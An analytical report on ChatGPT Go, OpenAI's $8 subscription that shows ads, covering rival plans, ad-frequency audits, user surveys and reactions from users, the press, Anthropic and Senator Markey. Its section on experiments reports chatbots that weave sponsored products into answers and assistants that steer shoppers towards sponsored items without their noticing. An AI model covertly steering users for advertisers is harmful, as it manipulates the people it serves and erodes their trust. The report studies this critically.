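OpenAI, however, chooses ads using what people have typed. Netflix also targets ads, but it relies on what people watch and buy. Its advertisers can aim at groups of viewers, such as people who may be shopping for a luxury car or a holiday, and match their own customer lists to its audience. A ChatGPT user may have explained in detail why they want to leave their job. Even with OpenAI's rules on sensitive topics, an ad based on that conversation could feel intrusive in a way that a car commercial during a drama does not. Streaming figures therefore cannot show how many Go subscribers will object to ads on privacy grounds.

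### Rival AI plans

Google AI Plus, a subscription that includes the Gemini chatbot, is more like Go than any video service is. In early 2026 it cost the same as Go in the United States and had no ads. Like Go, it launched first in other countries, at lower prices.

| Early 2026 | ChatGPT Go | Google AI Plus |
|---|---|---|
| US monthly price | $8 | $8 |
| Models | GPT-5.2 Instant | Gemini 3 Flash, plus higher limits on the stronger Gemini 3 Pro |
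| Other features | Ten times Free's uploads and images; longer memory | Image and video generation; 200 GB of storage, shareable with five people |
| Ads | US test announced or under way | None |

Android Authority recommended the Google plan on these terms, which seems right for anyone who could use the storage. The comparison is now dated, because by October Go had a newer model with a "Think" option, which removed one of the main complaints against it.

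Google sells an AI subscription for $8 without ads, but that price may not cover its costs. Google earns about $265 billion a year from advertising elsewhere, according to *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026), and can afford to lose money on Gemini to win users from OpenAI. It also shows ads in the AI-written summaries in its search results. Two days before OpenAI's announcement in January, Google said it had no current plans for ads in Gemini, but it didn't promise to keep them out for good.

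Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, went further and mocked ads in chatbots in a Super Bowl commercial. Android Authority wrote that OpenAI "increasingly looks like the odd one out", but that comparison, made early in the year, covered only Google and Anthropic. Because it left out the paid plans of Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Perplexity, it does not show that Go was the only paid AI assistant with ads, or that it still is. But for an American deciding how to spend $8 in early 2026, one ad-free alternative from a large company was enough to make Go's ads a real disadvantage.

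## What experiments and surveys show about ads in AI assistants

There appears to be no published experiment on ads in ChatGPT Go. The closest evidence comes from experiments with chatbots that worked ads into their answers and from outside researchers' counts of ads in ChatGPT. There are also several surveys, mostly about ads in AI assistants generally or on free plans. OpenAI has far better data than any of these researchers but has published only brief, general remarks about how users responded.

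### Ads inside the answer

In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and promoted products within its answers. It inferred each user's interests from the conversation, picked a matching product and mentioned that product wherever it was even slightly relevant. The researchers recruited 179 Americans online and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. They randomly assigned participants to three groups of about 60, which saw no ads, unlabelled ads, or ads with a small "Sponsored" link. Sessions lasted about half an hour.

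Most participants whose answers contained ads noticed brand names, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. About half of those whose answers included a "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and hardly anyone clicked on it. Participants rated GPT-4o's answers with unlabelled ads highest for helpfulness and credibility, above answers with no ads. GPT-4o was the stronger of the two models in the study. Participants whose answers included the label trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive. When the researchers then asked about the idea of ads in chatbot answers, participants in every group called it intrusive and worried about manipulation.

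A much larger study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), found a similar problem in two online shopping experiments with 2,012 people and five leading language models. The conditions ranged from ordinary search placement of sponsored products to covert promotion by an AI assistant. The assistants were very effective at steering people towards sponsored products, and most participants didn't notice. Labels like those in online shops didn't make the persuasion obvious enough.

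Tang and colleagues also measured whether advertising made the answers worse. On four of six standard tests, telling the model to advertise barely changed its scores. On the other two, scores fell from 64.6% to 62.2% for general knowledge and from 30.8% to 28.2% for coding. These losses are far smaller than the 60% that Ji and colleagues assume in their worked example, but such tests can't measure lost trust or information that users withhold. On a separate test of conversation, an AI judge scored answers with ads lower in every category.

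### Why ads below the answer are different

In these experiments the recommendation was the ad, so people could not get advice without advertising. ChatGPT's ads are labelled and appear below the answer. If they don't influence the answer, as OpenAI promises, a Go subscriber who ignores the ad gets the same advice as someone who never saw it. The experimental chatbot also advertised much more heavily, averaging nearly eight mentions per conversation. The strong steering and low awareness in these studies are therefore poor predictors of what happens on Go.

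The effect of labels on trust may carry over better. Qin, Lin and Zhang tested this in *When AI Advertises* (March 2026). According to Ji and colleagues, they found that an ad disclosure on a product the user had asked for made the AI seem less neutral, which made people trust it less. Ji and colleagues don't give the size of the effect or the number of participants, so their account can't show how much trust OpenAI might lose from a labelled ad. An ad label below an answer could also make users doubt that the answer is neutral, even if advertisers had no influence on it.

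Labels may also be easier to notice in ChatGPT than in the experiment by Tang and colleagues. OpenAI puts the whole ad in a separate box, while in the experiment the ad was part of the answer and the link was in the answer's corner. No study here measures how many ChatGPT users notice the box or understand what it is.

### Counting the ads in ChatGPT

Outside checks support OpenAI's description of where the ads appear. Deda (2026), in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, analysed 50,006 shopping and business questions that the search marketing company SE Ranking put to ChatGPT in the United States on 23 July. Every ad appeared below the answer, and no answer had more than one.

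Estimates of how often ads appear vary widely.

| Count | What it covered | How often an ad appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Deda | 50,006 commercial questions | 26% of answers |
| Wired | 500 varied questions on the free mobile app | About 20% of questions that opened a new conversation |
| Evertune | ChatGPT responses | One in eight, or 12.5% |
| Lurie and colleagues | More than 127,000 conversations from 335 prompts | 3,602 ads, or about one per 35 conversations |

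The Wired figure comes from *I Asked ChatGPT 500 Questions*, and the third row from Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*. Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa published their audit, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, on 5 August, and Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes it. The choice of questions probably explains much of the variation, since advertisers have more reason to appear beside a request for a hotel than beside a request for help with an essay. Timing matters too, as Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* reported that the share of responses with ads rose significantly within about two weeks of tracking in the summer.

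None of these figures separates Go from Free, so they don't show whether Go subscribers see fewer ads for their $8 fee. Wired tested only the free version, and Deda treated the two plans as one audience. The closest thing to a comparison between plans is informal. In March, Search Engine Land reported that digital marketer Glenn Gabe had found no ads on Plus accounts.

Researchers could compare how often ads appear on Free and Go without OpenAI's help by opening matching sets of accounts, asking the same questions at the same times and counting the ads. If 25% of answers had ads on one plan and 20% on the other, about 1,100 commercial questions per plan would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming each answer was independent. Fifty Go accounts would cost $400 for a month.

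Lurie and colleagues similarly tested for differences by income and race, using 91 accounts created to represent people from different kinds of neighbourhood. Accounts from lower-income neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. The odds fell by about 2% for every additional $1,000 of median household income, so they were about a third lower when that income was $20,000 higher. They found no significant relationship with race, but cautioned that their sample was too small to be sure.

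The researchers couldn't say what caused the income result. It could have come from advertisers' choices or from differences in the conversations, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI deliberately targets poorer people. The result is a little surprising because richer accounts might have seen more ads if advertisers pay more to reach people with money to spend. That is one possible reason for showing ads to Go subscribers, but the accounts in the study differed by neighbourhood, not by plan.

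Deda's figures also bear on two of OpenAI's promises. When an ad appeared, the advertiser's website was among the answer's sources in only 3.6% of cases, and the answer mentioned the brand in 4.4%. These figures are consistent with advertisers being unable to buy their way into answers, but they don't prove it. A better test would be to ask the same questions on Free accounts with and without the Ads-Free setting, and check whether answers mentioned advertisers' brands more often on the accounts with ads.

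In July, ads appeared on 29% of Deda's healthcare questions, although OpenAI's February post said that ads could not appear near topics "like health". These were commercial questions, so OpenAI may already have been applying the narrower rule about personal health that was on its help page by October. Ads also appeared on 29% of questions in the "News & Politics" category, but many of those questions were about newspaper or newsletter subscriptions. Deda did not test private conversations about a user's illness, where breaking the rule would matter most.

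Some ads had little to do with the question. Deda compared each ad with its question and with random questions, and found that about one in seven ads matched its own question no better than a random one. For example, someone looking for a dating app got an ad for a clothing retailer. Such ads may be less useful to a subscriber, but they probably also seem less like the result of surveillance.

### What people say about ads

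In a February 2026 Ipsos survey, 63% of US adults said ads in AI search results would make them trust those results less, according to Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows*. This is the broadest of the surveys here because it covers US adults in general, not only people who use AI assistants. But it asked about search results, which people may view differently from a personal assistant.

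A much smaller survey found stronger opposition. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 48 people from April 2025, well before ChatGPT had ads. Of the 48, 31 (64.6%) considered ads in a language model's responses unacceptable, two (4.2%) considered them acceptable, and the rest were in between. Even if the sample had been random, the 64.6% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

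When people explained their views, more than a third of the responses raised trust and objectivity, including the fear that hidden ads would influence people without their knowledge. About a fifth of participants worried that AI would make false claims about products. Both concerns are mainly about ads that an AI writes into its answer. OpenAI's format avoids much of this problem, so some of these people might have found it more acceptable.

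The market research company Zappi surveyed 1,000 American adults who already used AI assistants, more than half of them at least daily. It concluded that they weren't automatically opposed to ads, but that their trust was fragile when ads interfered with recommendations, personalisation or sensitive conversations. According to Ji and colleagues, 27% said they would become less willing to use personalisation once ads arrived. If people act on this, it matters for Go because longer memory is part of what subscribers get for $8. But they may not need to give up that memory, because ChatGPT lets users turn off its use for ads and keep it for their chats.

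In Zappi's sample, 61% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, and 31%, or about 310 people, had access to a premium AI subscription. Even separate answers from that group would not represent Go subscribers, because premium subscriptions include ad-free plans and other companies' products.

Only one of these surveys asked whether people would leave. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* found that 83% of 409 panel members who used AI assistants for answers said they would keep using free plans despite the ads. Forrester reported that 6%, or about 25 people, would switch to a paid plan. It also expected some people who dislike ads to move to ad-free rivals if the cost was comparable. In early 2026, Go subscribers had such an option in Google AI Plus, which also cost $8.

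Forrester's 6% is hard to apply to ChatGPT because "a paid tier" could mean either Go or Plus, and only Plus removes the ads. None of these survey results shows how people feel about paying for a plan with ads, or how much they would pay for Go without ads.

### OpenAI's report on trust

On 26 March, 45 days after the first ads appeared, OpenAI reported that it was seeing "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low dismissal rates, and that the ads were becoming more relevant. It updated the same post in May and August but added no new results on trust.

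OpenAI did not say what its trust measures were, how many people they covered or how large a change it could have detected. It also did not say whether it had compared people who saw ads with similar people who didn't. Without that comparison, trust could have stayed level because improvements to the model offset the harm done by ads. A measure based only on current users would also miss anyone who had stopped using ChatGPT.

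There was no separate result for Go either, and Go subscribers have very little effect on a combined result because Free has so many more users. Suppose Go subscribers were 2% of the people measured and their average trust score fell by 10 points out of 100. If nobody else's score changed, the overall average would fall by 0.2 points. OpenAI could truthfully report almost no change even though Go subscribers were unhappy.

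Low dismissal rates are even weaker evidence. Hiding an ad removes only that ad, so a subscriber who wants no ads gains little by doing it. Most people probably neither hide ads nor click on them. Ads that SE Ranking bought for itself on ChatGPT appeared more than 97,000 times and got 1,263 clicks, a rate of 1.3%. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, people objected to the ads but hardly ever used the link that explained them. Some instead asked the chatbot to stop advertising, and a count of dismissed ads would not include those requests.

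OpenAI's claims may still be true. The ads were few, labelled and below the answer, and no independent evidence here shows that they reduced trust in ChatGPT. But the March result comes from an early American test, so it can't show how people reacted after ads became more frequent, or how Indians felt when ads appeared on a plan they had used for a year.

### Why objections don't always lead people to leave

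The opposition that Xu and colleagues found is compatible with Forrester's finding that most people would stay. Calling ads unacceptable in a survey is easy, whereas leaving ChatGPT means finding another assistant and perhaps losing a long history of chats. People may also imagine worse ads than they eventually get. ChatGPT's audience kept growing while OpenAI was introducing ads, though it might have grown faster without them.

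People may also overstate their willingness to pay. About 1.1 billion people use ChatGPT each week without paying. If 6% of them took a paid plan because of the ads, OpenAI would gain 66 million subscribers. But its total rose by roughly 41 million between February and December, including people who subscribed for other reasons. The comparison is rough, since Forrester's panel doesn't represent the world and many countries got ads late or not at all, but it is a reason not to treat the 6% as a forecast.

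Behaviour, in turn, can understate the effect of ads on users. Someone may keep using a service because they haven't noticed the ads, as happened in the laboratory, or because they dislike every alternative. A Go subscriber might put up with the ads for months and then leave when a rival offers a similar plan without them. People who stay may still be getting less value from the plan because of the ads.

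### How to test ads on the $8 plan

In the clearest test, OpenAI would randomly assign Go subscribers to see ads or not, and keep the fee, model and allowances the same for both groups. It would then compare how many people in each group cancelled, how many moved to Plus or Free, and how much the rest used ChatGPT. Because the assignment was random, any difference too large to be due to chance would be an effect of the ads.

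An experiment on this scale has a good precedent. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) uses data from a platform that varied the number of ads in searches for apps for 66 days from September 2023. The experiment covered about 5 million users, each of whom stayed in the same group throughout. Some searches had too few eligible bidders to fill every ad slot. OpenAI would have the same difficulty, so it would need to record how many ads each subscriber actually saw. The control group still saw one ad per search, whereas a test of Go would need a group that saw none.

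A 66-day test would include two monthly renewals for every subscriber, enough to detect cancellations by people who leave soon after they notice the ads. A longer test would be better, because irritation can build up and the first ads may attract attention just because they are new. It would also show whether people start to withhold personal information, which could make ChatGPT less useful to them before they decide to leave.

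OpenAI has enough subscribers to detect small effects. If 5% of them cancel each month without ads, an experiment with about 31,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5.5%. Upgrades are probably rarer, and detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% would take about 163,000 people in each group, still a small part of the 3 million who had Go in 2025.

The test would also show whether ads on Go increase total revenue. Suppose they bring in $1 a month per subscriber. At a fee of $8, they would increase revenue if they drove away fewer than one subscriber in nine. At $5, the limit would be one in six. The limits could be higher, because some people who leave Go would still see ads on Free, and each one who upgraded to Plus would pay $12 a month more.

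A test on existing subscribers would miss people who refused to buy Go because of the ads. To include them, OpenAI would have to vary the offer people see before they sign up.

| Offer to new customers | Monthly fee | Ads |
|---|---|---|
| Current terms | $8 | Yes |
| Same price without ads | $8 | No |
| Higher price without ads | $11 | No |

Comparing the two $8 offers would show how many customers the ads put off. The $11 offer would show how many people would pay that much for Go without ads. To learn how many Plus subscribers would downgrade to that plan, OpenAI would also have to offer it to some of them. It might vary the offers by region, since people in the same country could easily compare prices and resent the difference.

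OpenAI's staggered rollout offers a less reliable substitute. Ads reached India in August and Bangladesh in October, so the company could compare how Go cancellations changed in the two countries in the weeks between. The result could be wrong if something else changed in only one country, such as a free offer ending. Outsiders would need OpenAI's cancellation figures to make even this comparison.

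## How users, the press and rivals reacted

OpenAI has not published cancellation figures for Go, so the main evidence of how subscribers felt about the ads is what they wrote online and what journalists reported. Most complaints are about ads in ChatGPT in general. Far fewer are about paying for a plan and still seeing ads, and only a couple of those clearly come from Go subscribers.

### App suggestions on the $200 plan

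Users complained about apparent ads in ChatGPT two months before OpenAI introduced advertising. On 1 December 2025 Kol Tregaskes, who had the $200 Pro plan, posted a screenshot on X of a suggestion to "Find a fitness class" with the exercise company Peloton. The suggestion was unrelated to his conversation, according to TechRadar's *The era of ads in ChatGPT begins* (2025). Tregaskes wrote that he would unsubscribe at once unless it was a test or a mistake. On Reddit, another user considered cancelling Pro, and a British subscriber reported seeing "ads" for two or three days.

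These were app suggestions rather than ads in the usual sense. ChatGPT had recently gained apps from companies such as Booking.com, Canva and Expedia, and it suggested them when they seemed relevant. A Reddit user called sami_exploring pointed this out and added that the suggestions were not new. But people had some reason to be suspicious, because a few days earlier a user had found code in ChatGPT's Android app that referred to an "ads feature" and a "search ads carousel".

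TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT* (2025) describes different responses from two OpenAI executives. On 5 December Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that anything that feels like an ad needs careful handling and that "we fell short". He said OpenAI had turned the suggestions off and was considering better controls. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the company was not testing ads and that any screenshots were "either not real or not ads". An X user, Ben Dickenson, replied that the real ones still eroded trust because they felt like ads.

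Turley's denial may have been accurate, but OpenAI announced its ad test 41 days later. The timing probably made some users more skeptical of the promises that came with the announcement.

The episode shows that OpenAI will back down when its best-paying customers complain, at least over a minor feature. It is a poor guide to how OpenAI will treat Go subscribers, because Pro subscribers were paying 25 times the later American price of Go and OpenAI had not told them to expect anything like an ad. TechRadar's reporter didn't mention Go, but he also distinguished between plans by price, writing that ads were perhaps to be expected on the Free plan but that nobody paying $20 or $200 should see them.

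### January and "paying to see ads"

On 16 January, OpenAI announced the US price of Go and the coming ads, and some people immediately objected to paying for a plan with ads. Under MacRumors' *ChatGPT Introduces Lower-Priced Subscription Tier, Ads Coming Soon*, a reader called sw1tcher wrote that OpenAI was adopting a business model in which customers pay and still see ads, and added "No thanks." The comment received 30 votes, the fifth-highest total. The top comment, with 71, was a joke that there was also a completely free plan for people who didn't use ChatGPT. Another popular comment called the service a waste of money and electricity. Some of these readers evidently disliked ChatGPT with or without ads.

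Press headlines sometimes emphasised the fee more than the users quoted in the articles did. IBTimes UK's *Paying to See Ads?* said Go had a catch that was "infuriating fans", but the article is mostly about fears that answers would get worse. In the only user post it quotes, Arunachalam B complained on X of "enshittification", the writer Cory Doctorow's word for how platforms get worse once they have a large audience. Oreskovic (2026), an editor at Fortune, sounded more resigned than angry, remarking that even AI had failed to come up with a different business model. Willison was mainly worried that ads might influence ChatGPT's answers.

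Android Authority's reviewer, who had apparently subscribed to Go, had been optimistic about the plan but wrote that OpenAI was alienating people who were willing to pay. The reviewer was "not thrilled" about keeping the subscription.

On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, rvz's thread *Our approach to advertising* drew 67 comments in about five hours. Most were hostile, citing privacy, Google's history and doubts that OpenAI would keep its word, but hardly anyone objected to the $8 fee. A few users were unconcerned. One argued that an advertiser would learn only that its product was relevant to a conversation, which was no "big deal". Another was relieved that OpenAI hadn't let advertisers steer conversations.

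PhoneArena, a site about mobile phones, asked readers whether they would pay $8 a month for ChatGPT if it still showed ads. The following counts are calculated from the percentages it published and its total of 21 votes.

| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No, a paid plan should have no ads | 11 | 52% |
| Yes, the higher limits are worth it | 5 | 24% |
| Would stay on Free regardless | 3 | 14% |
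| Would stay on Plus to avoid ads | 2 | 10% |

These 21 people were readers of one website who chose to vote, not a random sample. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share who expect no ads could be anywhere from about 32% to 72%.

Go could sell very well even if most people dislike the idea of it. In the poll, 24% said yes. If the same share of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users bought the plan, it would have about 290 million subscribers, more than twice as many as OpenAI forecast for 2026. This figure is only an illustration, because the poll isn't a sound basis for predicting sales.

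Complaints on forums need similar caution, because annoyed people are more likely to post than contented ones. If one in a thousand of the 3 million people who had Go in 2025 had complained online, there would have been 3,000 complaints, enough to look like widespread anger even though 99.9% of subscribers had said nothing. Such posts help explain why some people object, but they are almost no help in estimating how many do.

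### After the ads appeared

The first ads, in February, brought more complaints about advertising in general. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT is done’* takes its title from a Reddit user who thought there were better alternatives. Another said they would switch to Claude if they saw a single ad. Neither comment, as quoted, mentions Go, but TechRadar's reporter suggested that ads on top of an $8 charge might strike some people as "nickel and diming".

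Loganh1976 posted the clearest complaint from a Go subscriber on Reddit on 26 August. They wrote that there had been no ads when they subscribed and that they had never expected any to appear "months later". They called ads on a paid plan "one of the worst strategic decisions OpenAI could have made" and had started trying Claude, Gemini and Grok for the first time. The AI Downside's *‘I Just Feel Ripped Off’* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog critical of AI, quotes the complaint but doesn't say where the subscriber lives or whether they cancelled. The date fits a subscriber in Europe or India, where ads were starting that week.

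This subscriber had a better grievance than most who complained in January, because the terms changed after the subscriber had bought the plan. But this is only one person's complaint. The AI Downside says Go "users" reported ads but quotes only Loganh1976, and the phrase "ripped off" in its headline comes from a customer of Cursor, a coding tool. The blog does warn readers that forum posts are not a representative sample.

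### Little sign of a reaction in India

Press coverage shows little sign of a backlash in India, where one seemed most likely because many people had used Go without ads for up to a year. Two weeks before the launch, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI is bringing ads to ChatGPT in India* (2026) discussed whether readers should worry about their chats and privacy. It said that "paid plans including Plus and Pro" would stay free of ads, although Go is a paid plan that shows them.

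IANS gave Go's price as 399 rupees but likewise used "paid subscribers" only for people on more expensive plans. The mistake also appeared outside India. In October, gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026) described the ads as part of the free plan and compared them with ads on Spotify and YouTube, which people watch or listen to in return for free access.

By 1 December Business Today was writing about money instead, explaining how people whose free year was ending could avoid the renewal charge.

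The lack of complaints could have several causes. Many Indian users had paid nothing for Go, so they had little reason to complain about paying for a plan with ads. Others may not have minded a labelled ad below an answer. Some may have complained in Hindi or Tamil, or in places that English-language reporters don't follow. The coverage doesn't show which of these explanations is right, so the lack of complaints doesn't mean that Indian subscribers were happy.

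### Whether a fee should remove ads

The objection sw1tcher made rests on a common expectation that customers either pay a fee or see ads, but not both. Another MacRumors reader argued more broadly that anyone using a service that is "free, ad-supported, or below cost" is the product. Go is ad-supported, and OpenAI's explanation of the ads suggests it may also be below cost.

The best reply to complaints about ads on a paid plan is that the $8 fee pays for more images, uploads and memory than free users get, not for removing ads. Free users see ads too. Newspapers have long charged both readers and advertisers, and someone who wants to remove the ads can compare Go with Plus before buying.

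That answer is convincing for an American who subscribed after the January announcement, but less so for Loganh1976. A subscriber who bought a service without ads can reasonably feel that the fee covered the absence of ads too, even if the company never promised it.

People's expectations also seem to rise with the price. Pro subscribers threatened to leave over a suggestion that wasn't an ad, while PhoneArena's writer had "mixed feelings" about ads on the $8 plan. There may be a fee below which most people would accept ads, but these comments don't show what it is.

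### The fear for Plus

Within hours of the announcement, a Hacker News user called leonflexo pointed to OpenAI's promise to always offer "a paid tier that's ad-free" and concluded that "Plus will be next." Someone else wondered whether that would happen within 12 to 24 months. In koolba's thread *OpenAI to begin testing ads on ChatGPT in the U.S* (2026), the user silveira described people moving to a paid plan, the company putting ads on it, and people then moving to a more expensive one.

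Leonflexo read the wording correctly, since one ad-free plan at any price would satisfy it. The prediction has not come true, but the period Leonflexo suggested does not begin until January 2027. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep ads off Plus, since adding them might lead more subscribers to downgrade to Go.

In rvz's thread, the user ndiddy made the good counterargument that people who can afford to pay to remove ads are the people advertisers will pay most to reach. OpenAI therefore gives up some of its most valuable advertising with each subscriber on an ad-free plan, and its incentive to put ads on Plus grows as it gets better at selling them.

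OpenAI withdrew the app suggestions after Pro subscribers complained. But it added ads to Go in India and Indonesia after about a year without them, and kept them there. The change to Go is closer to what Plus subscribers fear, although OpenAI has told them that their accounts will not have ads.

### The Google and Facebook precedent

Battelle, who writes about technology and business, thought the first ChatGPT ads looked "harmless enough". He was concerned because Google had started the same way 25 years earlier, as had Facebook in 2012. He expected the rudimentary prototype to develop over the next few years into something that would probably "make Instagram look tame".

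On Hacker News, rpdillon supported the comparison by citing Google's October 2000 announcement of its AdWords text ads. Google said the ads would appear to the right of the search results, highlighted as sponsored and "clearly separate". rpdillon complained that in a recent screenshot, ads filled most of the page and looked almost like ordinary results.

Another user, acdha, suggested that this happens because a company can increase its advertising revenue without asking its users, and once it depends on that revenue, it is always under pressure to beat the previous quarter. Any complaints may come years later, whereas a higher subscription fee appears on the customer's bill. Go subscribers would find it hard to notice a gradual increase in ads, because OpenAI doesn't publish how many ads it shows.

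Some users defended Google, saying it still labels its ads and lets people hide them. Others replied that ordinary users click the first result without noticing the label. A stronger reply to Battelle is that Google's users had no comparable alternative. The Hacker News user 9cb14c1ec0 argued that leaving Google Search takes real effort but switching chatbots is easy, so OpenAI has less freedom to annoy people. Unlike users of a free search engine, Go subscribers can also stop paying.

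Events so far partly support Battelle's forecast. The visual ads announced in October are more conspicuous than the text format that gen-ai.news noted OpenAI had used until then. But ten months is too short to test a forecast about several years.

### The case for $8 with ads

PhoneArena's writer knew students and casual writers who couldn't justify $20 a month, and called $8 a "sweet spot" for them. This was a good argument in January, when Free users could run out of messages and Go subscribers couldn't. Someone who hit the limit every day and couldn't afford Plus might well consider an ad below the answer a minor drawback.

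The Hacker News user beering argued that Google has shown people prefer ads to fees, since otherwise a double-digit percentage of YouTube's users would pay for its ad-free Premium plan. Others replied that people put up with ads because they lack alternatives. The YouTube example supports showing ads on the Free plan better than it supports showing them on Go, where users pay a fee and still see ads.

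One reviewer's experience gives some support for tolerating ads. In August the reviewer tried ChatGPT's Ads-Free setting and was not sure it was worth the lower limits, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT will let you ditch ads for free*. One reviewer is not much evidence, but most people who commented in January had not tried the setting.

In January, PhoneArena's writer called Go an "awkward compromise", advising light users to stay on Free and people who rely on ChatGPT for work to buy Plus. The case for Go has weakened since then, because Free users now have unlimited everyday text chats too. Go may still be good value for people who create many images or upload many files, don't need the stronger model and don't much mind ads, unless an ad-free rival at a similar price suits them equally well.

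### Anthropic's commercials and Altman's reply

Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign on 8 February, the day before OpenAI's test began, satirised ads in chatbots. The commercials were titled "Deception", "Betrayal", "Treachery" and "Violation", and each ended with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", according to *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (Goldman, 2026). In one, a young man asks a muscular trainer how to get a six-pack quickly. The trainer answers like a chatbot, starts to offer a workout plan, then recommends insoles with a discount code.

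The marketing professor Scott Galloway called the campaign a "seminal moment" in the competition between AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said on television that the commercial was not about OpenAI or any other company, but the timing makes that hard to believe.

Altman had already replied on 4 February, after Anthropic released the commercials early. In a long post on X, reprinted in Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026), he wrote that the commercials had made him laugh but were "clearly dishonest". He said OpenAI would never run ads like the ones they depicted, and knew that its users would reject them. He added that Anthropic sold "an expensive product to rich people", whereas OpenAI had to reach billions of people who couldn't pay for a subscription.

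Altman was right that the commercials don't depict ChatGPT's ads. The trainer's recommendation is part of his answer, which OpenAI's principle of answer independence rules out. But Altman's argument about people who cannot pay doesn't explain why Go subscribers, who do pay, see ads. He pointed out that OpenAI shows no ads to Plus or Pro subscribers but did not mention Go subscribers.

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* makes a more careful case than the commercials and, unlike them, applies to OpenAI's actual ad format. It argues that even separate, labelled ads would give a company a reason to maximise the time people spend with its chatbot, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also argues that advertising tends to expand once a company has built it into its revenue targets, which is close to what acdha wrote on Hacker News. OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time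 spent in ChatGPT, but outsiders can't verify this.

In its statement, Anthropic conceded that ads which users choose to see might avoid some of the problems, that its own policy had drawbacks, and that other companies might reasonably decide differently. It said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider. Most of its income comes from business contracts and subscriptions, so refusing ads cost it less than it would cost OpenAI, and the refusal was good publicity. Its position is therefore not evidence that ads harm ChatGPT's users, though it did give people who wanted to leave an alternative.

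The dispute also led to false reports. Goldman describes fabricated headlines on X, including a supposed article in the trade publication Ad Age about last-minute changes to OpenAI's own Super Bowl commercial. The article and the website that carried it were both fake.

### Senator Markey's questions

On 22 January Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI about ads in chatbots. *Urges transparency from OpenAI on its announcement* (2026), from Markey's office, lists the companies and the main questions. Markey asked for answers by 12 February, and OpenAI started its test three days before that deadline.

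In his letter to Altman, Markey (2026) gave OpenAI credit for labelling its ads, placing them below answers and excluding minors. He still worried that companies could exploit people's emotional attachment to a chatbot, or pay to influence its training in ways users would never notice. He also noted that OpenAI had denied testing ads only weeks before it announced them.

Markey's most searching question was whether OpenAI would use what people said in sensitive conversations to choose ads later. OpenAI had said that ads would not appear near sensitive topics, but it had not addressed this. Someone who discussed a crisis with ChatGPT might see no ads at the time, then get one the next day based on the conversation. Markey called this kind of spillover "not only possible but predictable".

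OpenAI's public documents have since at least partly answered some of his nine questions: whether users can opt out, whether answers will contain paid recommendations, how users will recognise an ad, and whether OpenAI will use conversations to personalise ads.

Journalists sometimes misreported how OpenAI used conversations to target ads. Tom's Guide wrote in February that OpenAI would not use subscribers' conversations to target ads, although OpenAI had said from the start that it would match ads to the current chat.

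Anthropic's statement that Claude would remain ad-free answered Markey's first question to the company. Markey asked OpenAI nine questions, none of them about charging a fee for a plan with ads. His question about whether users can opt out matters most to Go subscribers, because they are the only individual users who see ads and have no setting to turn them off.
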